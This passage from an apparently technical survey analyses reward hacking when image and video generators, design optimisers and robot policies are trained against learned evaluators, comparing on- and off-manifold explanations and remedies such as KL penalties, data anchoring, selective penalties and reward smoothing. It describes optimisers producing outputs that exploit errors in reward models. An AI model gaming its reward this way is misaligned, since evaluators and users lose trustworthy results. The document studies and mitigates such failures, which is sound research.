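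In the argument, p can be any distribution. A real generator is less flexible and stops training before it reaches the optimum. Even so, Jena and colleagues observed severe collapse when they trained only low-rank corrections. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is also optimal.

Jena and colleagues conclude from this result that reward hacking does not come from deficiencies in the reward, contrary to Clark and colleagues. They use "reward hacking" to mean that the model produces only a very small set of samples, which need not involve any exploit. If the reward is perfect, x* is the best possible picture, and a generator that repeats it isn't exploiting any error in the reward. Its outputs lack variety, but no average of scores for single pictures can measure that. If the reward is imperfect, x* may well be an exploit, but the proof doesn't show whether it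 lies on the manifold.

### Over-concentration with a perfect reward

Guidance can also remove variety that the stated objective would have kept. Dandapanthula and Boffi's result for guidance from a single draw is one example, with Gaussian data and a quadratic reward that contains no errors. Huang and colleagues derive comparable formulas for three other procedures. The data have standard deviation s, the reward is −(x − a)² for a target a, and λ is the guidance strength:

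- Exact tilting samples from the original density multiplied by exp(λr(x)).
- Exact control adds a push uₜ at each time t, chosen to minimise the total of ‖uₜ‖²/(2λ) over time minus the final reward.
- Greedy guidance follows the current reward gradient through the generator's Jacobian at every moment, without allowing for later pushes.

For s = 1, a push at time t moves the finished output by Mₜ times its size, where Mₜ is the factor introduced for the flow map. Passing the gradient back through the generator multiplies it by Mₜ as well, and the integral of Mₜ² from 0 to 1 is π/2. Let y be the output without guidance and x the output with it, and set λ = 1. Exact control uses the gradient at the final output, −2(x − a), for the whole plan. This gives x = y − π(x − a), and therefore

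x − a = (y − a) / (1 + π).

Greedy guidance uses the gradient at the output it currently predicts, so the remaining distance to a shrinks at the rate 2Mₜ² at every moment. By the end,

x − a = e^(−π) (y − a).

Both procedures multiply every output's distance from the target by a constant c, which multiplies the variance by c².

| Procedure | Variance | Variance at s = λ = 1 | Variance under exact tilting with the same shift in the mean |
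|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilting | s² / (1 + 2λs²) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Exact control | s² / (1 + πλs)² | 0.058 | 0.241 |
| Greedy guidance | s² e^(−2πλs) | 0.002 | 0.043 |

The third column exaggerates the difference, because λ = 1 represents different amounts of optimisation in different procedures. The last column allows for this by raising λ in exact tilting until the mean moves as far as it does under the other procedure. When exact tilting multiplies the mean's distance from the target by c, it leaves a variance of c, whereas the other two procedures leave c². Greedy guidance therefore keeps only about 1/23 of the variance that exact tilting leaves for the same shift. Dandapanthula and Boffi's single-draw formula gives a variance of 0.135 at unit values, which does not conflict with these numbers because the formula describes a different algorithm.

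If the target is instead at a = 1, one standard deviation from the original mean, greedy guidance produces outputs with mean 0.957 and standard deviation 0.043. These outputs are almost identical, but each is a value that the original distribution often produces, and the evaluator has made no error. Near-identical outputs alone are therefore not evidence for either view of where exploits lie.

Total variance can mislead in the other direction. Dandapanthula and Boffi also guided samples on a two-dimensional checkerboard towards a single point. Total variance was 0.457 with exact tilting, but 1.930 with one-draw guidance and 1.397 with eight-draw guidance, because many samples stayed in distant squares. An image generator could likewise make near-copies of a few very different pictures and still have a high total variance. Detecting this requires measuring variety within groups of similar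 pictures as well as across all of them.

### What a decisive measurement would need

To determine whether exploits are on-manifold or off-manifold, a study would have to compare them with the reward model's own training images and prompts. It would hold some of these out when training the reward model and measure their distance from the rest, as a baseline for ordinary variation. Optimised outputs would count as off-manifold only if they were clearly further from the training data than the held-out examples were. Comparing them with photographs or with the untuned generator's outputs would measure departure from a different distribution.

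The distance should be measured with several networks that share no pretraining with the evaluator and play no part in the optimisation. Since likelihood and reconstruction error both give better scores to simple pictures, each optimised picture should be compared with one that has a similar amount of detail. One could also train a classifier to tell optimised pictures from the evaluator's training pictures. Its success alone would be weak evidence, because it might be detecting a harmless mark that the generator leaves on all its outputs. A comparison with ordinary outputs of the same generator would show how much of the success came from such marks.

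The study would still have to test how the reward model's errors relate to distance from its training data. People would rate the optimised pictures and a sample of unoptimised ones at every distance, without seeing the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates optimised pictures that lie as close to its training data as held-out pictures do, those exploits are on-manifold. If its errors are small at that distance and grow farther out, and the optimised pictures lie far out, that would support the off-manifold view. Both kinds of exploitation could occur in the same run, so the study would need to save pictures throughout the optimisation. It would report variety separately, using many pictures for each prompt.

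## Where exploits fall when the true score can be checked in design and control

In engineering design and robot control, a simulator or a complete set of measurements can often supply an exact true score. Image quality has no such score, because people disagree about which picture is better and cannot rate every output of an optimisation. With a true score, researchers can see when the evaluator's score diverges from it, but they still have to work out whether the output lies outside the evaluator's training distribution.

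### Gradient ascent on a learned surrogate

In offline design, engineers have a fixed collection of past designs with measured results and can't test new designs along the way. They train a network f̂, the surrogate, to predict the result of a design x, and then improve a design by repeating

x ← x + η∇f̂(x),

where η is the step size. The surrogate does the job of a reward model, and no generator stands between the gradient and the design to filter it. Researchers call whatever supplies the true score at the end the oracle.

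Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) assembled eight problems of this kind in *Design-Bench*. To test plain gradient ascent, they took 200 steps from each of the 128 best training designs and recorded the highest true score among the 128 results, averaged over eight runs. The last column of the table is for a method described below.

| Task | Design | Oracle | Best training design | Plain ascent | Conservative surrogate |
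|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 8 DNA letters | Measurements | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | 10 DNA letters | Measurements | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL | Molecule | Trained model | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| NAS | Network architecture | Training the network | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | 86 numbers | Trained model | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Ant | 60 numbers (robot body) | Simulator | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
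| D'Kitty | 56 numbers (robot body) | Simulator | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | 5,126 numbers (robot controller) | Simulator | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

Ascent started from the best training designs, so a final true score below the best training score means that ascent made even the best design worse. This clearly happened on Ant, where the true score fell by almost half as the optimiser raised the surrogate's score. On TF Bind 8, ascent reached more than twice the best training score. Every string of eight DNA letters is a valid design there, and the training set contains about half of them, so ascent could hardly move far from the training data. The off-distribution view predicts this difference between the two tasks.

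The superconductor result is harder to interpret. Its oracle is a random forest, which predicts by averaging the labels of similar training examples, so it gives even an impossible compound a score within the ordinary range. The oracle might therefore not detect failures far from the data.

### Rare designs and thin manifolds

Trabucco and colleagues drew 3,200 designs uniformly at random from the design space of several tasks to find out how common good designs are. The random designs generally had lower true scores than those in the dataset. Trabucco and colleagues take this as a sign that valid designs lie on a thin manifold.

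The test shows that good designs are rare, which is a weaker claim than that they lie on a surface. Suppose good robot bodies filled a box half as wide as the design space in each of 60 dimensions. A random design would land in the box about once in 10¹⁸ draws, yet an engineer could change any of the 60 numbers slightly and stay inside. The box has no normal directions, so rarity alone doesn't show that the gradient has a component pointing off a surface.

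Surrogates for the robot tasks could also make errors close to the data. Trabucco and colleagues took one D'Kitty design and turned only the base of its front right leg, and small turns sharply reduced the true score. A surrogate that smoothed over such a drop would be wrong about designs very similar to its training examples.

A design far from the data can still be good. If the true score is a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and the data contain the best x₁ and the best x₂ but never both together, the best design combines the two. A surrogate that has learned the sum can find this design. In a small demonstration with the true score −x² − y², gradient ascent found a design far better than any in the training set.

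### Lowering the score where ascent leads

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, change how the surrogate learns. During training, they repeatedly run 50 steps of ascent from training designs x₀ to reach new points x_T. They then minimise

½ E[(f̂(x₀) − y)²] + α (E[f̂(x_T)] − E[f̂(x₀)]),

where y is the measured result. The first term fits the data. The rest lowers the score at points that ascent reaches and raises it on the data to compensate, with α setting the strength.

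The earlier example in the plane shows what this does to a linear surrogate w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose data all lie on the horizontal axis. Ascent moves each point by s(w₁, w₂), where s is the total step size, so the penalty pulls w₁ and w₂ towards zero at rates αsw₁ and αsw₂. The data resist the pull on w₁, because a wrong w₁ would spoil the fit, but they put up no resistance for w₂. Training ends with

w₁ = v / (v + αs) and w₂ = 0,

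where v is the average of x₁² over the data. For v = 1 and αs = 0.1, the slope along the axis is still 0.91, and the arbitrary slope away from it has gone. In the version where the true score peaks at x₁ = 2, the surrogate's slope beyond the peak would still be 0.91, so ascent would continue past it.

For this linear surrogate, conservative training removes the off-manifold exploit and leaves the on-manifold one. The large gain from conservative training on Ant, from 0.293 to 0.944, therefore favours the off-manifold explanation. But conservative training can also lower a flexible network's score at on-manifold points that ascent reaches, so the gain doesn't prove that the exploits were off the manifold. Conservative training used 50 ascent steps and plain ascent used 200, but this difference is unlikely to explain the gap. Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score at every step, and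 it stayed higher with the conservative surrogate as the steps continued.

They also prove that, for large enough α, the surrogate's average score at the points reached is no higher than the average true score there. The proof assumes that the network is approximately linear in its weights and that the true score is limited in how steep it can be. The result covers only the average, so the surrogate may still overrate individual designs. A very large α would keep the optimiser from leaving the data at all, which would rule out gains like those on Ant, where the best results were well above anything in the data.

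### Surrogate and oracle in regulatory DNA

In *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) designed promoters and enhancers, short DNA sequences that control how active a gene is. They trained an oracle on all of their measurements and a surrogate on a random half, without the sequences that scored above the 95th percentile.

In one test, Yang and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on the surrogate to design enhancers for a line of human blood cells. DNA letters are discrete, so the optimiser adjusted the probability of each letter at each of 200 positions. The researchers scored both these probabilities and the definite sequence obtained from them. The surrogate's score kept rising, but the oracle's score for the definite sequences rose sharply and then dropped. When the surrogate was trained only on sequences below the 60th percentile,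 the oracle's score for the probabilities followed a similar course.

Yang and colleagues expected gradient ascent to produce adversarial examples and were surprised when it initially worked. At first, the surrogate's gradient pointed towards sequences that the oracle also rated highly, even though the surrogate had not been trained on the best ones.

The oracle's score for a sequence of probabilities may be as unreliable as the surrogate's, because a position that is 60 percent A and 40 percent C doesn't exist in DNA and so lies outside the data by construction. A definite sequence is always valid DNA, so an impossible input can't explain a fall in its score, although the sequence may still be unlike those in the training set.

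A single run on yeast promoters, which used reinforcement learning instead of reward gradients, showed the same pattern. After about 80 rounds the surrogate's score jumped, while the oracle's rose briefly and then declined. The yeast data come from a library of random sequences, so they don't lie on a thin manifold of natural promoters that the generator could leave. Any fixed sequence of 80 letters differs from a random one in 60 positions on average, so by this measure an optimised promoter is no further from the training data than a new random one. It can still be unusual in other ways, such as the number of binding sites it has for regulatory proteins.

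The oracle is also a network, and its training data include the surrogate's, so the two probably share errors. A fall in the oracle's score while the surrogate's rises is good evidence of an exploit. If both scores rise, part of the gain may come from a shared error, which only an experiment in cells could detect.

### Critics and actions in control

A robot's policy chooses an action a in each state s. A critic Q(s, a) predicts the total future reward, and the policy can improve by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. The state corresponds to a prompt, the action to a picture and the critic to a reward model. In offline reinforcement learning, the critic learns only from logged behaviour. The true score is the return, the total reward the policy actually collects in the simulator. The data's support is the set of states and actions the log covers.

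In *SPAR*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how far critic gradients push actions outside the support. They start from a policy that imitates the data and add corrections from a decoder, which turns a code z into a change of action. One version freezes the decoder and trains a network to choose z by following the critic's gradient through the decoder, much like noise optimisation with a fixed generator. The other samples several corrections and trains the decoder towards those the critic scores highly, without using the critic's gradient.

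On Pen-Cloned, where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, one measure was the distance from generated actions to the nearest actions in the data. The 95th percentile of this distance, divided by the corresponding boundary of the data, was 6.32 with the critic's gradient and 0.98 with sampling. The table shows normalised returns on this task and on a large maze, for three weights on the critic.

| Task | Weight on critic | Critic gradient | Sampling |
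|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-Cloned | 0 | 72.1 | 67.8 |
| Pen-Cloned | 0.5 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| Pen-Cloned | 2 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| Large maze | 0 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Large maze | 0.5 | 21.6 | 71.0 |
| Large maze | 2 | 35.0 | 57.5 |

On Pen-Cloned, the two versions earned similar returns, even though one chose actions far outside the support. In the maze, the gradient did much worse than sampling, but the distance from the support was measured on Pen-Cloned, so the evidence that actions left the support and the evidence of poor performance come from different tasks.

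Zhao and colleagues explain the drift geometrically. A gradient step with a component normal to a curved surface leaves the surface by an amount proportional to the step. The average of two nearby points on the surface lies only about κd²/8 off it, where d is the distance between the points and κ is the curvature. That comparison applies to gradients that act directly on the action, but here the gradient passed through a frozen decoder, which should block the normal component if the decoder's outputs stay near the data. The training objective did not penalise unusual codes, so a more likely cause is that the optimiser chose codes unlike those the decoder had seen.

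Averaging points that are far apart can give a point off the manifold. For example, the midpoint of two opposite points on a circle is the centre, which is not on the circle. Zhao and colleagues give this kind of averaging as the main reason a simpler version, which predicts a single correction per state, collapsed to a return of 0.1 on Pen-Cloned. That version also followed the critic's gradient, so its collapse could easily be mistaken for an exploit of the critic.

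### Gradients at actions the critic never saw

Where the critic's gradient is taken matters, as well as where the action ends up. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a critic's gradient to guide policies that produce an action by gradually removing noise. The critic had been trained only on finished actions. Taking its gradient at the noisy, unfinished action produced the highest critic scores of any gradient method across 20 simulated tasks, but poor returns. They attribute this to actions outside the data that exploit the critic. Returns were much better when they first estimated the finished action and took the gradient there.

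Guidance can lead to worse actions even when the critic has no errors. In a one-dimensional demonstration, the critic was the negative squared distance to the best action, which was correct everywhere. Guidance from the noisy action still ended at a worse action, because a change that improves the noisy action need not improve the finished one. Some of the lost return may therefore come from the guidance method. The high critic scores for poorly performing actions still point to real overestimation.

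Zhou and colleagues got better returns when they replaced the Jacobian of the policy's network with the identity than when they passed the gradient back through the network. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for pictures. Zhou and colleagues argue that the Jacobian makes the gradient too sensitive to small changes in the noisy action. Any benefit from filtering out the gradient's normal components was smaller than this harm.

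Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared critic gradients on broad and narrow data. They trained a critic on each dataset and used it to pick the best of 16 actions proposed by an imitation policy and, separately, to guide the policy with the critic's gradient.

| Data | No critic | Best of 16 | Critic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exploration (return) | 58.4 | 572.5 | 629.5 |
| Narrow behaviour (success, %) | 3.0 | 38.6 | 23.3 |

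On narrow data, using the critic to rank the policy's own proposals raised success from 3 to 39 percent, while using its gradient raised success less. This would be expected if the critic is reliable near the data and less reliable where the gradient leads. The gradient still raised success to nearly eight times the unguided level, so most of its effect was not exploitation. The narrow tasks also differ from the broad ones in other ways, including giving rewards only for reaching a goal. Yao and colleagues chose the gradient's strength separately for each task, with zero among the options, which would hide some of the harm that a fixed strength might do.

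### What the data determine about a gradient

The same work includes a proof of why coverage matters. Suppose that the data contain a single action a₀(s) for each state s, so that training checks the critic only at those pairs. In simplified form, Yao and colleagues add to the critic the function

h(s, a) = c(‖a − a₀(s)‖) · vᵀ(a − a₀(s)),

where v is any vector and c equals 1 at short distances and falls smoothly to 0 at longer ones. At a = a₀(s), h is zero, so the critic's predictions on the data and its training loss stay exactly the same. Its gradient with respect to the action, however, changes by v. Since v can be anything, the loss leaves the gradient completely undetermined, even at the training examples themselves. A similar bump elsewhere can change the critic's score for any uncovered pair by any amount.

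If the data instead fill a whole neighbourhood of actions, a function that is zero throughout that neighbourhood also has zero gradient there, so the values determine the gradient.

The example in the plane falls between these cases because its data determine the slope along the axis but not across it. An optimiser that follows the component across the axis leaves the data, as naive guidance did in the analysis by Guo and colleagues. Melamed and colleagues proved that, after ordinary training, that component is left over from the random initial weights.

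The proof requires a network flexible enough to represent h. It doesn't imply that the gradient is wrong, since a correct gradient fits the data equally well. Real networks tend to extrapolate smoothly, which may be why ascent on the DNA surrogate worked at first.

### Errors inside the support

Good coverage does not guarantee an accurate gradient either. Yao and colleagues give an example in which the true score is −a for actions between −1 and 1, and the critic's score is −a + ε sin(ka). The critic's error never exceeds ε, but with ε = 0.01 and k = 201, its gradient at zero is about +1, while the true gradient is −1.

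The damage from such an error is small. Ascent from zero stops at the first ripple, at about a = 0.005, where the true score has fallen by only 0.005. More generally, if the evaluator is within ε of the true score at both ends of the path and ascent has not lowered the evaluator's score, then

f(end) ≥ f̂(end) − ε ≥ f̂(start) − ε ≥ f(start) − 2ε.

Wrong gradients alone can therefore lower the true score by at most 2ε, so a large drop requires a large error in the surrogate's score itself. On Ant, the true score of the best starting design fell by at least 0.27 on average, so the surrogate's errors at the start and end must add up to at least that much. The starting design was a training example, which suggests that most of the error was at the end.

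Yao and colleagues also show when a nearly correct score is guaranteed to have a nearly correct gradient. If the score is off by at most ε and the gradient of its error changes at a rate of at most L, then the gradient is off by at most √(2Lε), provided the accurate region extends far enough in every direction. For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.14. Harmful exploits inside the support must therefore come from places where the score is badly wrong despite nearby data, for example because labels are sparse, noisy or biased.

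### How far this carries over to pictures and text

The argument about coverage applies even more strongly to pictures. Each comparison fixes only the difference between two scores. Even if the score were linear, determining its gradient for a single prompt would take 786,432 independent comparisons, one for each value in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Preference datasets contain only a few pictures for most prompts, so most of the gradient's normal component must come from pretraining, from other prompts and from the way the network extrapolates. How much of this component affects the output still depends on the generator, and the frozen decoder on Pen-Cloned shows that a fixed generator does not guarantee protection.

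Results from control may overstate the harm that exploits outside the support of the training data would do in image generation. A critic learns partly from its own predictions about later states, so its errors can compound, and one bad action can put the robot in a state where every later prediction is unreliable. Image reward models instead learn directly from people's choices, and each image is a single decision.

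Errors inside the support are probably more important for pictures than these experiments suggest. A simulator's results aren't biased toward attractive faces or saturated colours, so surrogates trained on them can't learn that bias. Human labels can train a reward model to give wrong scores even in regions with plenty of data, and adding more of the same labels across the manifold would not correct those scores.

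Text, like DNA, is made of discrete symbols. To follow a reward gradient directly, an optimiser has to work with mixtures of words, which no annotator has rated, and then convert them into definite words. A mixture's high score may disappear after conversion, as an off-manifold exploit's would, or persist in a fluent sentence that the reward model overrates. Scoring both versions, as Yang and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these cases, but someone would still have to judge the sentence. Unlike the random yeast promoters, most random strings of words are meaningless, so an optimiser can also leave the narrow set of plausible texts.

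## What successful and failed remedies imply about where exploits lie

Keeping the generator near the data should be enough to prevent off-manifold exploits, but only a better reward model will remove on-manifold ones. Researchers have tried both kinds of remedy on image and video generators.

Most studies of penalties train the generator with policy gradients, not reward gradients. A policy-gradient method samples several outputs for a prompt and makes the ones that scored above average more likely, so it finds an exploit only if the generator samples something close to it. A reward gradient can point toward outputs that the generator would almost never sample. Policy-gradient results may therefore understate how often reward gradients lead off the manifold. Of the generator-training experiments below, only those on smoothing use reward gradients.

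### The KL penalty in two directions

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ p_ref) = E[log p(x) − log p_ref(x)], with x drawn from p,

where p is the output distribution of the tuned generator and p_ref that of the original. It charges the tuned generator for making outputs that the original would rarely make. The forward divergence, KL(p_ref ‖ p), draws x from p_ref instead, and charges the tuned generator for no longer making what the original made.

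Training with the reverse penalty maximises E[r(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref), and the best possible p is proportional to p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β). For any two outputs, *GARDO* derives the ratio

p(x₁)/p(x₂) = p_ref(x₁)/p_ref(x₂) · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β).

If a malformed picture is a million times rarer than a good one under p_ref, its score must be 13.8β higher for the tuned generator to make both equally often. But if two equally good pictures are equally common under p_ref and the evaluator overrates one by 3β, the tuned generator makes that one 20 times as often as the other. In theory, then, the reverse penalty defends strongly against off-manifold exploits but only weakly against on-manifold exploits.

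In practice, nobody can compute this divergence for the finished outputs of flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. Passaro and colleagues explain that existing methods instead penalise an upper bound on it, the divergence between whole generation paths. At each step, this penalty depends on the squared difference between the tuned and original networks' predictions on the tuned generator's unfinished pictures.

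### Anchoring the generator to data

Ye and colleagues think that the reverse penalty fails because it measures the difference on unfinished pictures, which drift during training into regions where the original network had little training and its predictions are unreliable. When they tuned the video generator Cosmos2.5 with policy gradients and a large penalty (β = 0.1), the divergence stopped rising midway through training, but unrealistic noise textures still appeared in the videos later.

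A stable divergence can still be large, however. The path divergence adds up the differences at all steps, so it registers small shifts that accumulate. If the total had stayed close to zero, the original generator would have made such textures almost as often as the trained one. The penalty also covers only the 10-step sampler used in training, whereas the test videos used 35 steps.

The remedy, Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), uses the forward divergence, which requires only examples of data. Up to a constant, this divergence equals the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model. DDRL therefore trains the network to predict the noise added to real videos, while also making the network's own high-scoring videos more likely. DDRL doesn't need the original network during training.

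Ye and colleagues prove that the best distribution under DDRL is proportional to p_data(x) exp(r(x)/β), the same form as before. The proof requires the reward to enter the objective as −exp(−u), where u is the reward minus a kind of average, divided by β. In practice, they omit this transformation to keep reward scales comparable.

The transformation can change how often the generator makes an off-manifold exploit. Suppose that all real data score the same and that the exploit scores Δ more. If the generator makes the exploit with probability m, reward adds mΔ/β to its objective, and the forward-divergence penalty is −log(1 − m). The best m is 1 − β/Δ, so an exploit with Δ = 10β would make up 90 percent of outputs. Under an exact reverse penalty, the same exploit would make up only about 2 percent if the original generator made it once in a million draws.

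NVIDIA, where several of the researchers work, lists it as an advantage that the forward divergence does not depend on the regions where hacking might occur. But this also means that the divergence does not directly penalize the generator for entering those regions. DDRL also divides rewards by their spread within each group, so the calculation doesn't describe its training exactly. DDRL's protection against hacking probably comes from the network itself, since the same weights have to keep denoising real videos well.

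Ye and colleagues had 15 people make about 9,600 comparisons between pairs of videos without knowing which method made them. Half of the voters had co-authored the study. The baselines were FlowGRPO, which uses the reverse penalty, and DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty and starts all samples for a prompt from the same noise. The table shows results for text-to-video generation with VideoAlign, a learned evaluator of video quality, as the reward. The last column is each method's share of wins against DDRL minus DDRL's share.

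| Generator | Method | Reward | Margin against DDRL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Original | 0.408 | −22.9 |
| 2 billion parameters | DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 |
| 2 billion parameters | FlowGRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 |
| 2 billion parameters | DDRL | 0.604 | 0 |
| 14 billion parameters | Original | 0.359 | −8.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | DanceGRPO | 0.494 | −4.9 |
| 14 billion parameters | FlowGRPO | 0.476 | −6.7 |
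| 14 billion parameters | DDRL | 0.555 | 0 |

For the smaller generator, DanceGRPO reached a higher reward than DDRL, so voters may have preferred DDRL only because it had optimised less. That can't explain the result for the larger generator, where DDRL had both the highest reward and the most votes.

Ye and colleagues stopped all training after 128 rounds to limit hacking. At that point, both baselines did better against DDRL than the original generator did, which suggests that they had improved on the original. When training ran for 256 rounds, voters preferred the original generator's videos to those of either baseline.

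Part of DanceGRPO's gain came from trading one component of the reward for others. On the smaller generator, its VideoAlign scores for visual and motion quality rose enough to raise the average of the three scores, even though its score for matching the text fell from 1.69 to 1.50. This part of the failure comes from how the reward weights its components, and it could occur even if each score were accurate.

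DDRL also works without real data. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text and used pictures from the original generator as the anchor. The versions they compared had similar text accuracy, at 0.823 for DDRL, 0.845 for FlowGRPO and 0.846 for DanceGRPO. Voters preferred DDRL's pictures by 22 points over FlowGRPO's and 53 points over DanceGRPO's.

The baselines produced simplified pictures with large, centred captions. Many real posters look like that, and the reward correctly scored the text as legible. Anchoring therefore helped against a failure that may well lie on the manifold of natural pictures.

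### Penalised and unpenalised runs at equal reward

As with MIRA, a fair test of a penalty compares runs at equal reward. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared policy-gradient runs with and without a KL penalty once the runs had reached similar rewards. Both showed similar hacking, such as repeated styles and missing backgrounds. Liang et al. conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes to appear, but they base this on what they saw, without measurements or human ratings.

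*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports results that support the same conclusion. FlowGRPO, trained on PickScore, reached a PickScore of 23.41 without the penalty and 23.31 with it. Its score on ImageReward, which it had not trained on, was 1.24 without the penalty and 1.28 with it, compared with 0.87 for the original generator. Its aesthetic score was slightly higher without the penalty. The penalty made little difference to these held-out scores, although they may miss defects that people would notice.

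Other researchers report that the penalty does help. *iADD* (2026) compared the variety of pictures at a fixed reward and the reward at a fixed variety. The penalty reduced hacking, but the penalised version did worse than the paper's own method without a penalty. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator on an aesthetic score, using only animal names as prompts. DDPO, a policy-gradient method without a penalty, ended up making similar pictures for every prompt, while PRDP, which includes a KL penalty, still showed the animals. However, the penalty was not the only difference between the runs, because PRDP uses neither policy gradients nor reward gradients. It trains the generator to predict the difference in reward between two of its pictures.

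The failure of the reverse penalty in Liang and colleagues' work doesn't show that staying near the data would fail. Their result seems to favour the on-manifold view, since a working penalty should at least have removed the off-manifold exploits. But Ye and colleagues would predict the same result, because they think the reverse penalty is unreliable where it is needed.

Liang and colleagues had more success with a second reward. When they trained only on GenEval, the generator often left out the background. Adding a human-preference score restored richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but the generator still learned shortcuts after long training. GenEval doesn't assess backgrounds, so the second reward added a missing criterion.

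### Penalising only the doubtful outputs

*GARDO*, also a policy-gradient method, applies the KL penalty to only about 10 percent of the pictures in each batch. To choose them, it compares the training reward r with two other evaluators, an aesthetic score and ImageReward:

U(x) = w(r(x)) − average of w(r₁(x)) and w(r₂(x)),

where w is the share of the batch that x beats on the score in question. A picture that beats 95 percent of the batch on the training reward, but only 20 and 30 percent on the other two, has U = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The pictures with the highest U receive the penalty.

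The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval. Neither the training nor the choice of pictures used PickScore or HPSv3.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 |
| Penalty on doubtful pictures | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 |
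| The same, with a bonus for variety | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, the selective penalty raised HPSv3 from 6.91 to 8.61 at nearly the same GenEval score, while the ordinary penalty did not. PickScore hardly changed until GARDO also included a reward for variety.

*GARDO* treats disagreement between evaluators as a sign that a picture lies outside their training distribution. But the evaluators can also disagree about an ordinary picture, because GenEval counts objects and the aesthetic score rates beauty. A correct but ugly picture would have a high U whether or not it lay outside that distribution. The selection also adds the scores of two more evaluators to the training, so its success fits the view that the evaluator needs improvement at least as well as the view that the generator needs to stay near the data.

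GARDO also lets the generator move far from its starting point over a long run, because it replaces the reference with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. Some of that movement is useful. A generator trained with GARDO on prompts with one to nine objects drew ten objects correctly in 38 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for the original generator and 9 percent for one trained with a strong penalty on every picture.

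### Smoothing the evaluator

A different remedy changes the score that the generator follows. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, work with reward gradients and compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack. They replace the score of a picture with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around it:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ) over all δ shorter than ρ.

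Finding the exact minimum would be expensive, so they take one step of length ρ against the gradient and use the score there. For small ρ, this gives

r̃(x) ≈ r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖,

so a picture scores well only if its original score is high and doesn't fall steeply nearby. They apply the same idea to the generator's weights, first changing them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward and then computing the gradient for the update. The evaluator itself needs no retraining.

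One experiment tested whether steep scores are less trustworthy by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measuring sharpness, the average of r(x) − r̃(x), during training. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so both held-out scores tended to be lower when the reward was sharper. Training time alone could explain both correlations if sharpness rose steadily while quality fell. The correlations also use scores from other evaluators, not human ratings.

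The table shows results for two reward-gradient methods, DRaFT-LV and AlignProp, trained with HPSv2 as the reward, on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. Unlike DRaFT-LV, AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of the last sampling steps.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with smoothing | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
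| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with smoothing | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

AlignProp on its own shows mild signs of hacking, since HPSv2.1 rose while PickScore fell. With smoothing, all three scores rose. Kim and Sim also report gains on the larger generators SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. A study with 17 people supported their results, but they consider it too small for firm conclusions.

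Smoothing raised the HPSv2.1 score as well as the held-out scores, so it didn't work by slowing the optimisation, as MIRA's penalty on changes in the picture may have done. However, some of the gain on PickScore may reflect errors that PickScore shares with HPSv2. A comparison at equal HPSv2.1 scores would show how much of the improvement was real.

Smoothing did not always keep the tuned generator closer to the original. Kim and Sim measured the Fréchet inception distance between the two generators' images. Smoothing lowered this distance from 76 to 49 for ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 for DRTune, another reward-gradient method. DRTune's held-out scores also improved with smoothing, so staying closer to the original can't explain the whole benefit.

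These results are better evidence about the shape of the exploits than about their location, because smoothing removes narrow peaks in the score, and those can lie on or off the manifold. In the earlier example in the plane, the learned score is x₁ + 0.5x₂. Taking the lowest value within a distance ρ lowers this score by 1.12ρ everywhere, so smoothing leaves the gradient at (1, 0.5) and the off-manifold exploit remains. An evaluator's broad preference for saturated colours would survive for the same reason, even on the manifold.

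### Why robust training turns gradients toward the manifold

Smoothing could still favour the manifold if the score changes more erratically away from it. Work on classifiers gives some reason to expect a link between robustness and gradient direction. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) calls a model robust off the manifold if noise normal to the manifold accounts for little of the model's total response to noise. The paper shows that, for very small noise, this is the same as having a gradient that points mostly along the manifold.

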